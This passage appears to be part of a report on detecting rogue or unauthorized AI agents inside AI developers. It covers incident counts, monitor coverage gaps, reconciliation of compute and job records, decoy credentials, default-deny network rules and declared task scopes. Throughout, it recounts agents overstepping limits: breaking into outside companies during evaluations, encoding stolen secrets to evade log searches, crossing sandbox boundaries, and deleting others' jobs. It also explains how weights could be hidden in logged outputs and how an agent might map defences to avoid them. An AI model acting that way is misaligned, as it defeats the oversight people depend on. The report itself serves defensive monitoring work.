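A specific search can also fail when an agent disguises its activity. The agents at Hugging Face encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. The investigators did much of this work with an open model on their own machines, because the safeguards of the commercial models they tried first blocked the attack data.

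Several incidents also began with a task that the agent couldn't complete as intended. Two of the Claude models had trouble reaching their targets, and a third had broken its target. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

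Organizations could first examine runs that have made no progress for hours, which are easy to identify without interpreting the agent's motives. But many harmless agents will get stuck too, so being stuck isn't evidence of wrongdoing. It also took many attempts for OpenAI to know which tasks were unsolved, whereas an office agent may attempt a particular task only once.

### Why the known incidents are a biased sample

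Incident reports include only the incidents that someone found. If a search covers 80% of the relevant runs, catches 75% of the rogue ones among them and finds six, the true number is probably about ten. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 is therefore best treated as a lower bound for runs like those it searched.

The figure is also uncertain because there were so few incidents. The four runs against one company were not independent, so it is safer to count three incidents. Even if the search missed nothing, three incidents in 141,006 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

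How people search for incidents also affects what the incidents seem to have in common. All four of Anthropic's break-ins involved unexpected internet access, but that is what its staff were looking for. They could have missed an agent that misused its access within the company's own network. Conspicuous misbehaviour is also more likely to be recorded, as it is in reports by OpenAI's employees.

The average detection delay among known incidents is probably shorter than the true average, especially for recent incidents. By early December 2026, an incident from September could be on record only if someone had discovered it within about three months. If another September incident takes as long to find as the early Opus 4.6 break-in did, nobody will know about it until the following spring.

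Reports may have clustered in the second half of 2026 because one discovery led to another, even if agents weren't misbehaving more often than before. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI identify its agents, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the missing transcripts.

Rates also depend heavily on which runs are counted in the denominator. The four break-ins involved seven runs, about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. For the hypothetical fleet of 10 million runs a month, that rate would mean one rogue run roughly every seven months. A rate of 1 in 23,500 would mean about 425 every month. Much of the difference arises because the wider search included many kinds of transcript that have little in common with a hacking exercise.

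Neither figure is a good estimate for office agents, because in these evaluations developers instructed models to break into systems, switched off some of the usual safeguards, and sometimes gave them tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

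Clear limits can also have a large effect. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run, the model took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. It never did so after researchers added a forceful note that access was prohibited. Office agents with well-defined permissions may therefore go rogue much less often than these agents did.

Similar behaviour can still occur in other kinds of work. Anthropic built simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that an agent couldn't complete without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in real work, because the tasks were designed to provoke such attempts. But the differences between models suggest that a company's base rate could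 change a lot when it replaces the model behind its agents.

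## Finding agents that nobody approved

A search of old transcripts can find a rogue agent only if its transcript exists and the search includes it. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that recorded a fourth break-in, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If nobody logs an agent's runs, neither a search nor a monitor that reads trajectories can find them, however high the monitor's detection rate, so someone has to discover that the agent exists before anyone can judge what it did.

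METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this danger inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its term "rogue deployment" means roughly what this report calls an unauthorized internal deployment. According to URIBurner's summary, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. This limitation is reassuring only if somebody notices the deployment, because people won't try to shut down an agent they don't know about.

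### Why a gap of 0.1% can matter

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage. If the gap were exactly 0.1%, 10,000 of the hypothetical fleet's 10 million monthly runs would go unmonitored. If the fleet's 10 rogue runs a month were spread evenly over all traffic, about one every eight years would go unmonitored.

Now suppose five of the 10 rogue runs are in the gap. The monitor still catches 90% of the rogue runs it reads, or 4.5 on average, but its overall detection rate is only 45%. Even a monitor that caught every rogue run it read would catch only half of the total.

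This kind of concentration is plausible. OpenAI's unmonitored traffic came mostly from custom or local setups, and people who build their own may leave out the usual restrictions as well as the monitoring. An agent trying to avoid monitoring might also move to an unmonitored setup.

If rogue runs are concentrated in the gap, they are much easier to find there. Five rogue runs in 10,000 is a base rate of 1 in 2,000, about 1,000 times the rate in the monitored traffic. Connecting the gap to the same monitor would add 4.5 true alarms and about 10 false ones a month, a precision of 31%. For this company, connecting the last few custom setups would help far more than any improvement to the monitor.

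The share of OpenAI's traffic that went unmonitored may have been much larger than 0.1%. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a three-week exercise that began on July 21. One researcher from each of two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI with access to its code and the monitor's prompts. METR estimated that monitoring covered 75% to 94% of the traffic, which would leave 6% to 25% unmonitored.

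OpenAI's and METR's figures don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's covered coding agents in March, while METR's covered internal agent traffic up to July 21, when OpenAI was still expanding the system. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

Both figures also depend on how the organization counts the total. If it counts only runs that pass through systems it knows about, an unregistered agent's runs are missing from the total too, and measured coverage can be 100% while that agent keeps working.

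### Anthropic's unmonitored agents

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes a real case. According to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated offline monitoring. The task involved starting other agents, which were also unmonitored, and old instructions caused the main agent to start them with a setting that skips permission checks.

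One of the agents deleted many jobs, which are programs that people had started on the cluster. The damage led Anthropic to find the agents and shut them down. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no logs of the run. The lack of logs also kept Anthropic from noticing what had happened sooner.

The case supports the idea that rogue activity may be concentrated in coverage gaps, since the agents that lacked monitoring also lacked permission checks. But it is only one case, and the damage was unusually visible. If the sub-agents had read confidential files instead of deleting jobs, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

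Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have blocked the attempt to skip permission checks. But thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company as saying that its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees, or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources. Two weeks later, when Anthropic announced wider monitoring, it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls should help in cases like this one, where the employee apparently didn't intend to avoid monitoring. It would be harder to stop someone who did intend to, or an agent with enough access to change the controls.

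Anthropic's report considers eight routes to catastrophe, including "persistent rogue internal deployment." Anthropic argues that such a deployment would probably be caught, but thezvi is not convinced. They disagree partly because of the definition. A deployment large and lasting enough to cause a catastrophe should be easier to detect than most, but that is little evidence about whether anyone would detect a small one.

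### A gap that also hid itself

Another failure at Anthropic shows how long a coverage gap can last. The company uses *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access.

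The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging of their results, so there were no alarms to review. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

This gap concerned misuse by people, not rogue agents, but comparing two counts would have revealed it without anyone reading a transcript. The platforms had handled 133 million exchanges, and the classifiers had logged no results for them.

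### Comparing records that should agree

*Reconciliation* means comparing independent records that should match. Accountants do it when they check a company's books against its bank statements. A payment that is on the bank statement but not in the books needs an explanation, even if it looks ordinary.

Reconciliation can find an agent without any record of what the agent wrote or thought. Casar pressed Anthropic for evidence of this kind after the evaluation incidents, because a transcript can repeat a model's own mistaken beliefs. Four comparisons are especially relevant to unauthorized deployments:

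| Records to compare | Suspicious mismatch | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time used and registered jobs | A busy processor with no registered job | A crashed job left some processes running |
| Access to model weights and approved services | An unknown program loads a model | A researcher didn't tag an experiment |
| Agent accounts and named owners | An active account that nobody recognizes | The owner changed teams |
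| Outgoing data and logged requests | More data leaves than the requests explain | A backup or software update |

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. A program needs them to run its own copy of the model, so access to them is a useful signal. But an agent that calls a company's existing model service doesn't need its own copy, and neither of the first two comparisons is likely to reveal it.

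An agent that nobody approved still needs an account. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, describes agents, such as one that sorts support tickets, that work through single-purpose accounts with no human identity attached. An organization can't look up the person behind such an account unless it keeps a separate list of owners. If it doesn't keep that list current, every reorganization will produce a batch of mismatches.

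Tighter access rules make all four comparisons more informative because they reduce the legitimate activity that could explain a mismatch. In spring 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. An unfamiliar program loading a model deserves immediate attention if only 20 approved services can load one, but it means very little if any researcher's script can.

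Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to approve access to weights. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's weight protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders. A capable rogue agent might resemble such an insider.

### An example with harmless mismatches

Suppose an AI developer has a cluster of 10,000 processors. Last week, the machines' meters recorded 1.5 million processor-hours of use, and the job register accounts for 1.47 million. That leaves 30,000 processor-hours, or 2%, unexplained.

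An unauthorized agent that ran its own copy of a model on eight processors all week would use 8 × 168 = 1,344 processor-hours. This is less than 5% of the unexplained time and about 0.09% of all use. If the unexplained time normally varies by several thousand hours from week to week, the agent's use won't stand out in the total.

The developer therefore has to match individual records. Suppose it finds 600 blocks of computing time with no registered job. It then checks which of them loaded the weights of a large model, and which of those came from an account with no named owner.

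| Cause | No registered job | Also loaded a large model | Also had no named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed job still running | 400 | 40 | 2 |
| Untagged experiment | 180 | 60 | 7 |
| Maintenance or clock error | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorized agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 600 | 101 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.17% | 1% | 10% |

At ten minutes each, investigating all 600 mismatches would take 100 hours. The last ten would take less than two.

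The example makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the unauthorized agent fails every check, but an agent that used an employee's account would have a named owner, so the last check would clear it. The second is that untagged experiments usually have owners on record, but a researcher who forgets to register a job may also forget to register its account. If 50 of the 60 untagged experiments had no named owner, 53 mismatches would remain and precision would be about 2%. As with a second monitor, each extra check helps less if its errors tend to overlap with those of the previous one.

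Organizations have more control over these false alarms than over those from a behavioural monitor. A scheduler that refuses to start untagged jobs would remove 180 of the 600 mismatches in the example, and one that cleans up after crashes would remove most of another 400. The number of harmless mismatches should also drift less when a new model arrives, because its jobs still need to be in the register even if it works in an entirely different way.

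Reconciliation depends on the records being independent. If an agent can edit the job register, it can add an entry for itself and remove the mismatch. The meters and the register should therefore be under separate control, and no agent should be able to change both. Reconciliation also misses an agent working inside a job that somebody registered for another purpose, because both records are then correct.

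Comparing computing time with jobs might well have missed Anthropic's unmonitored agents, since an employee with legitimate access had started the work. Comparing the number of requests reaching the model service with the number reaching the monitor would have been more promising. Any request that reached the service but not the monitor would have revealed a coverage gap, whoever was responsible.

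How often to compare the records depends on how fast an agent could do damage. Anthropic's guide cites the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A weekly comparison would be quick by that standard, but it could still leave an agent undetected for seven days. Request counts are easy to compare every few minutes, but it takes far more work to ask the owners of 600 unexplained jobs what they were doing.

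### Do the logged outputs account for what happened?

Outgoing data is harder to reconcile. Suppose a model service logs 2 billion tokens of output a day, about 8 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token, and the network sends 10 gigabytes. The extra 2 gigabytes are addressing, formatting and encryption. If an agent could hide another gigabyte a day within normal variation, it would need 1,000 days to copy out a terabyte of model weights. But it could send a stolen password in a fraction of a second, and comparing totals would not reveal it.

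The totals also match if someone who controls the server hides the stolen data in the logged answers, by choosing words that look natural but encode pieces of the weights. Stealing a terabyte this way would take at least 125 days, even if every byte of the daily 8 gigabytes carried stolen data, but a thief might be willing to wait.

In 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a defence against this. A trusted copy of the model reprocesses the logged prompts, and the system checks whether the model could have produced the logged answers. The answers may not match exactly, because small numerical differences between machines can change which word comes next. The check therefore has to allow for this harmless variation while leaving as little room as possible for hidden data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, with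 a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. That would make the theft at least 200 times slower, extending the 125 days to about 68 years.

A million checks of honest output would still produce about 100 false alarms. But the base-rate problem is less serious here, because a thief who needs months to copy a model must leave evidence in a great many answers, while false alarms from numerical noise should be scattered.

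*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to check whether a service ran the model it was supposed to. The service and the trusted copy use the same random seed, which removes most of the legitimate variation in word choice. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model compressed to four bits per number from the original with an AUC above 0.999. A second version, which also compares compressed records of the model's internal activations, needed only two tokens. This matters for reconciliation because someone could run a compressed model, log its answers as the full model's, and use the computing time saved for something else.

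Both methods check only logged outputs, so neither can show that there were no unlogged ones. To show that, a developer would have to estimate how much computing time the logged outputs needed and compare it with the time its processors were busy. The estimate depends on details such as how many requests the service handled at once. If it were accurate only to within 5%, up to 500 of the 10,000 processors in the example could be running something else without creating a clear mismatch, and the unauthorized agent needed only eight.

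### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months.

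The law also requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deletion of jobs at Anthropic probably met neither condition, since it injured nobody and Anthropic believes it was a mistake.

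New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Shorter deadlines don't help with incidents that nobody discovers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies also report what share of their models' outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and how many staged attacks reach a human reviewer. The second figure matters because later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged.

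If a company published its monitoring coverage for each type of deployment, a high average would be less likely to hide a poorly monitored cluster. But the figures would still leave out unregistered agents unless the company counted its models' outputs independently of the monitor, for example at the servers that produce them.

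## Signals defined by rules, decoys and declared task limits

A monitor can look for some signals without learning a baseline of normal behavior, because the organization has decided in advance that legitimate agents have no reason to produce them. One is a busy processor with no registered job. Others appear in agents' own records, such as the use of a decoy password or an attempt to reach a forbidden server.

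Such signals also remain more useful as traffic grows. Their strength as evidence is their likelihood ratio, which compares how often they appear in rogue and harmless runs, so it doesn't depend on the number of runs. If no harmless run shows the signal, ten times as much traffic still produces no false alarms. If one harmless run in 10 million shows it, tenfold growth raises the hypothetical fleet's false alarms from one a month to ten, which one person can review.

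Alarms for unusual behaviour can't become that rare among harmless runs, because a detector that flags the most unusual 1% of the fleet's runs will raise 100,000 alarms a month even if every agent is doing its job.

### Decoys

A decoy is a planted credential, file or account with no legitimate use. Security teams set decoys for people long before AI agents existed. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, describes fake emails planted in mailboxes and documents with false passwords that send a signal when someone opens them.

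*WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers approving loans. The students could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. When fake requests made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the misuse. Repeat offenders are easy to catch this way because someone who diverts ten loans at random has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of choosing at least one fake. The fakes in the experiment also promised large commissions, which probably made them more likely to be chosen.

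An agent with a single goal may not look around as much. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested agents that tried to steal records from a mock company service. At first, a debugging page exposed a real key, and the decoys were elsewhere on the service. In both runs, the agent ignored the decoys, took the real key and had the records after six requests.

Ghifiardi then put a fake key on the debugging page instead. In 19 of 20 new sessions with a smaller model, the agent used the fake key and the system cut off its access. No agent got the records, but none got them in the 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had closed the page either, so the decoy improved detection without adding protection. Its 95% detection rate also depended on its position, because the agents' instructions specified which pages to explore. A decoy in a folder that rogue agents seldom open would catch far fewer.

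#### Harmless agents that take the bait

The case for decoys assumes that legitimate users never touch them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims 100% precision for decoy tools with names such as "admin_shell", but it infers this figure from the design, on the grounds that no harmless request leads to them, rather than measuring it. The detector also raises an alarm when a text merely mentions one of the names, so an agent could set it off by reading the detector's documentation.

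Ghifiardi's tests included three legitimate agents that ran on language models. One had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page anyway, used the fake "leaked" key it found there instead, and lost its access. Another saw the fake key but didn't use it. The third ran out of time. Three agents are far too few to give a useful rate, but the first case shows that a harmless agent can use a decoy.

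Reading a decoy is much weaker evidence than using it. The blogger obormot, in *Honeypots for AI Agents*, favours decoys over defining normal agent behaviour, but notes that a well-behaved agent may read credential files while gathering context. Zeltser, who describes a decoy tool server, warns that an organization's own agent will connect to it in every session unless someone excludes it. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a similar product that can raise an alarm when an agent connects or only when it calls one of the fake tools.

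The choice matters most in a large fleet. Suppose 5% of the harmless runs search a folder that contains a fake key. An alarm on reading the file would go off 500,000 times a month. If one in 10,000 of those agents then tried the key, an alarm on use would go off 50 times. But if half of them tried it, as one of the two did in Ghifiardi's test, the alarm on use would still produce 250,000 false alarms. An organization should therefore test its decoys on ordinary agents first, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

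Decoys can also fail because they look fake. *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that a skilled attacker will recognize credentials made from a template because they lack the specific names and settings of real ones. Looking fake matters less for the random values that *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding in a test environment to detect cheating. An agent that reproduces a long random value must have read it somewhere, and an honest agent has no reason to look where the testers hid it.

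### Rules about what an agent may do

*Specification-based detection* starts with a written description of what a program may do and raises an alarm when the program does anything else. In the 1990s, Calvin Ko and colleagues applied this idea to Unix programs with special privileges. R. Sekar and colleagues later combined specifications of network protocols with anomaly detection. Unlike a signature, which lists forbidden behaviour, a specification can catch an attack nobody has seen before.

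This works well for a backup program that reads certain files and sends them to one server. Nobody can write such a complete description for a general-purpose agent, but an organization can still specify parts of the agent's environment. The most useful example is a *default-deny* network rule, which blocks all outgoing connections except those on a list.

Anthropic asks outside organizations that run cybersecurity evaluations on its pre-release models to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model's own service, and its own computing clusters have a similar rule. In these evaluations, an attempt to reach any other server is strong evidence that something is wrong, because the task doesn't require it.

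#### When harmless agents hit the block

Harmless agents may hit a block quite often in ordinary work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of the security company's data from June 2026. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers also use for downloads. When the security software blocked it, the agent tried several variations, then switched to another tool, which the software also blocked.

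Switching tools after a block used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, according to Sophos, but harmless agents now do it routinely. This has lowered the likelihood ratio of a rule that flags such switching, even though the rule hasn't changed. A fixed rule doesn't need a baseline to operate, but changes in harmless activity can still make its alarms less informative.

Over-eager agents are a particular problem for rules about credentials. These rules accounted for more than half of the blocking alarms in Sophos's data, counted by machine. One popular add-on for coding agents decrypts saved browser data to automate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless in context but still thinks the rule should block it, because some actions are risky whatever the motive. That is a good reason to keep the block, but an alarm is not always evidence of a rogue agent.

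The security company Elastic describes a harder case from July 2026. Processes running under Claude Code on a developer's Mac opened a tunnel that exposed a local service to the internet, logged in through the public address, and installed background programs to keep the tunnel alive. Several rules raised alarms, but Elastic concluded that the evidence fitted both a developer managing a private dashboard and something more serious.

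An organization can make its network rule more informative by removing innocent reasons to break it. Suppose 2% of the fleet's harmless runs, or 200,000 a month, hit the block because they need software packages from the internet. If the organization provides an approved internal copy of the packages, perhaps only one harmless run in 10,000 will still hit the block, or 1,000 a month. If the detection rate stays the same, the likelihood ratio will be 200 times higher.

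However, an agent may be able to reach the internet through the internal server, as OpenAI's agents did through a package server of this kind. A network rule also can't detect an agent that deletes the wrong files without leaving the company's systems.

### Comparing actions with a declared scope

If the developer in Elastic's case had written down the agent's task, analysts could have checked whether it included a public tunnel. A *declared scope* lists the systems an agent may touch, what it may do to them and which connections it may make. A monitor then compares each action with that list.

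*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect declared task limits and counts a run as a violation if at least one tool call breaks them. The tasks can't be completed within those limits, so an agent that succeeds must have broken them, but an agent that fails may have broken them too.

#### Anthropic's August 2026 practices

After the break-ins by its models, Anthropic asked outside evaluators, among other practices, to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Evaluators should phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can be false, as it was in three of those incidents, and an agent that discovers a connection then has no explicit instruction against using it.

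Evaluators should also give their monitor the scope. The monitor should track the model's thinking, actions and network traffic in real time, and if a run goes outside the scope, it should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task as intended often look for other ways to finish it.

The real-time classifier that Anthropic announced in August enforces a simpler limit inside the company's own evaluations. Escape attempts and unexpected internet access are prohibited in almost any closed evaluation, so the classifier doesn't need a record of each agent's usual behavior.

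#### Limits in everyday coding

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a related classifier, which decides whether a coding agent's actions may go ahead without asking the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real over-eager actions, which gives a block a likelihood ratio of about 200 (83% divided by 0.4%).

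That ratio is for single actions. If errors are independent, a harmless session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. At one company that uses the system, about 10% of sessions include a block, though some are presumably correct. In the hypothetical fleet, sending every session with a block to a reviewer would mean reviewing a million sessions a month. Instead, the system tells the agent to find a safer approach, and it stops and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

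In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily approved overwriting the project's history.

#### What happens when the scope is vague

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much such vagueness matters. They recorded the actions of three coding agents on maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. Each agent's own permission checker then judged the same actions twice, first with only the user's original request, then with an added sentence stating the permitted scope.

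| Checker | Forbidden and permitted actions blocked, original request | Likelihood ratio | Forbidden and permitted actions blocked, written scope | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% and 42% | 0.8 | 92% and 2% | 46 |
| Codex | 8% and 10% | 0.8 | 74–80% and 3% | 25–27 |
| Qwen Code | 20% and 29% | 0.7 | 80% and 2% | 40 |

With the original requests, a block was no evidence of a violation. The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of projects, while the test's answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

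Written scopes also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues ran all 128 tasks again with each agent, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden action. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the statement of scope raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with another. In a larger and more varied set of tasks, the effect for the first model was only 2.6 percentage points. A declared scope can thus lower the base rate and make the remaining alarms more informative.

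Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Busy employees will write less complete and less accurate ones. Turning written limits into automatic controls is also difficult. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers write for coding agents. An automated count estimated that built-in permission settings could enforce 16.6% of them, and manual review showed that the true share was even lower. The settings can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for instance, because they don't inspect what a file contains.

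A monitor also needs information about what an action affects. A command to cancel job 4172 may be allowed or forbidden depending on who owns the job. In a separate comparison of ten checker setups, Yang and colleagues found that written scopes cut the overall miss rate from 58% to 9%, and that adding the tools' earlier outputs cut it to 2%. The monitor must then enforce the scope. In one run, Codex's checker identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

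Asking the user to approve every action is a poor substitute for a clear scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already received at least 50 requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but the decline suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. A user is more likely to think carefully if asked once, at the start, about the scope.

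### The signals in the hypothetical fleet

The table applies these signals to the fleet with 10 million runs a month, 10 of them rogue. The rates are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Signal | Rogue runs with it | Harmless runs with it | Likelihood ratio | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour | 50% | 1 in 100 | 50 | 5 | 100,000 |
| Action outside declared scope | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 8 | 10,000 |
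| Blocked outgoing connection | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Use of a decoy credential | 20% | 1 in 2 million | 400,000 | 2 | 5 |

A team that can investigate about 1,000 alarms a month could check nearly all the decoy and network alarms. It would find between three and five rogue runs a month, depending on how many set off both kinds of alarm. If it spent the same time on a random sample of the alarms for unusual behaviour, it would find one rogue run about every 20 months. The scope check detects the most rogue runs, but it raises so many false alarms that it is better suited to blocking actions automatically than to alerting people.

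Suppose a new model raises every run's score for unusual behaviour by one standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 9% of harmless runs will exceed the old threshold, or more than 900,000 a month. A change in working style alone won't affect the decoy alarms. But if the new model also tries stray credentials in one of every 10,000 harmless runs, false decoy alarms will rise from five to 1,000, and the likelihood ratio will fall to 2,000.

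### What security experts expect to work

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The three who assessed behavioural signals favoured anomaly detection as the most practical method, and one called it the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before. But a security engineer who had worked on detection described years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that". In the engineer's experience, handwritten signatures for known threats worked better.

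The two views are compatible, because the experts favoured anomaly detection for new threats, while the engineer was describing signatures' good record against known ones. That record tells us little about how signatures would perform against a new kind of rogue agent. The evidence is also thin, since only one engineer assessed signatures, and the three experts who favoured anomaly detection knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous rogue attack. The study appeared in June, before AI developers disclosed the break-ins.

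Those three experts also agreed that the most reliable sign of an autonomous AI was doing far more than a task required. This may distinguish an AI agent from a human attacker, but it is much less useful when most of the traffic comes from legitimate agents, which often do more than necessary too. A declared scope is more helpful here because it shows which extra work the organization permits.

Another expert predicted that a rogue agent inside an institution would first map the security tools around it, which he called "digital landmines", and then use only approved software. Such an agent might avoid decoys and blocked connections, so these signals could miss it even if they raise few false alarms.

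### New conduct and ageing rules

Rules can miss behavior that nobody anticipated. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested detectors on malicious tools that agents might install. Suricata, a widely used signature-based detector, missed the attacks because its signatures describe known exploits, not how agents' tools behave.

This objection is weaker against rules that protect a resource than against rules that describe a technique. A default-deny network rule applies to unfamiliar programs as well as familiar ones, and a fake key works as a decoy however an agent finds it. Someone still has to decide which resources to protect. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for instance, wouldn't have broken a network rule. Anomaly detection is still useful for such gaps, if a team reserves only part of its alert budget for it.

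Rules also become outdated when permissions change, and a monitor that still enforces an old ban raises false alarms about actions that are now allowed. Exceptions can cause missed detections instead. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores rules that broad.

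Unlike agents' habits, a list of permissions changes only when somebody edits it. An organization can record who made each exception and why, and set a date for the exception to expire. After every change, the organization can also test the list by staging one action that should now pass and one that should still set off an alarm.
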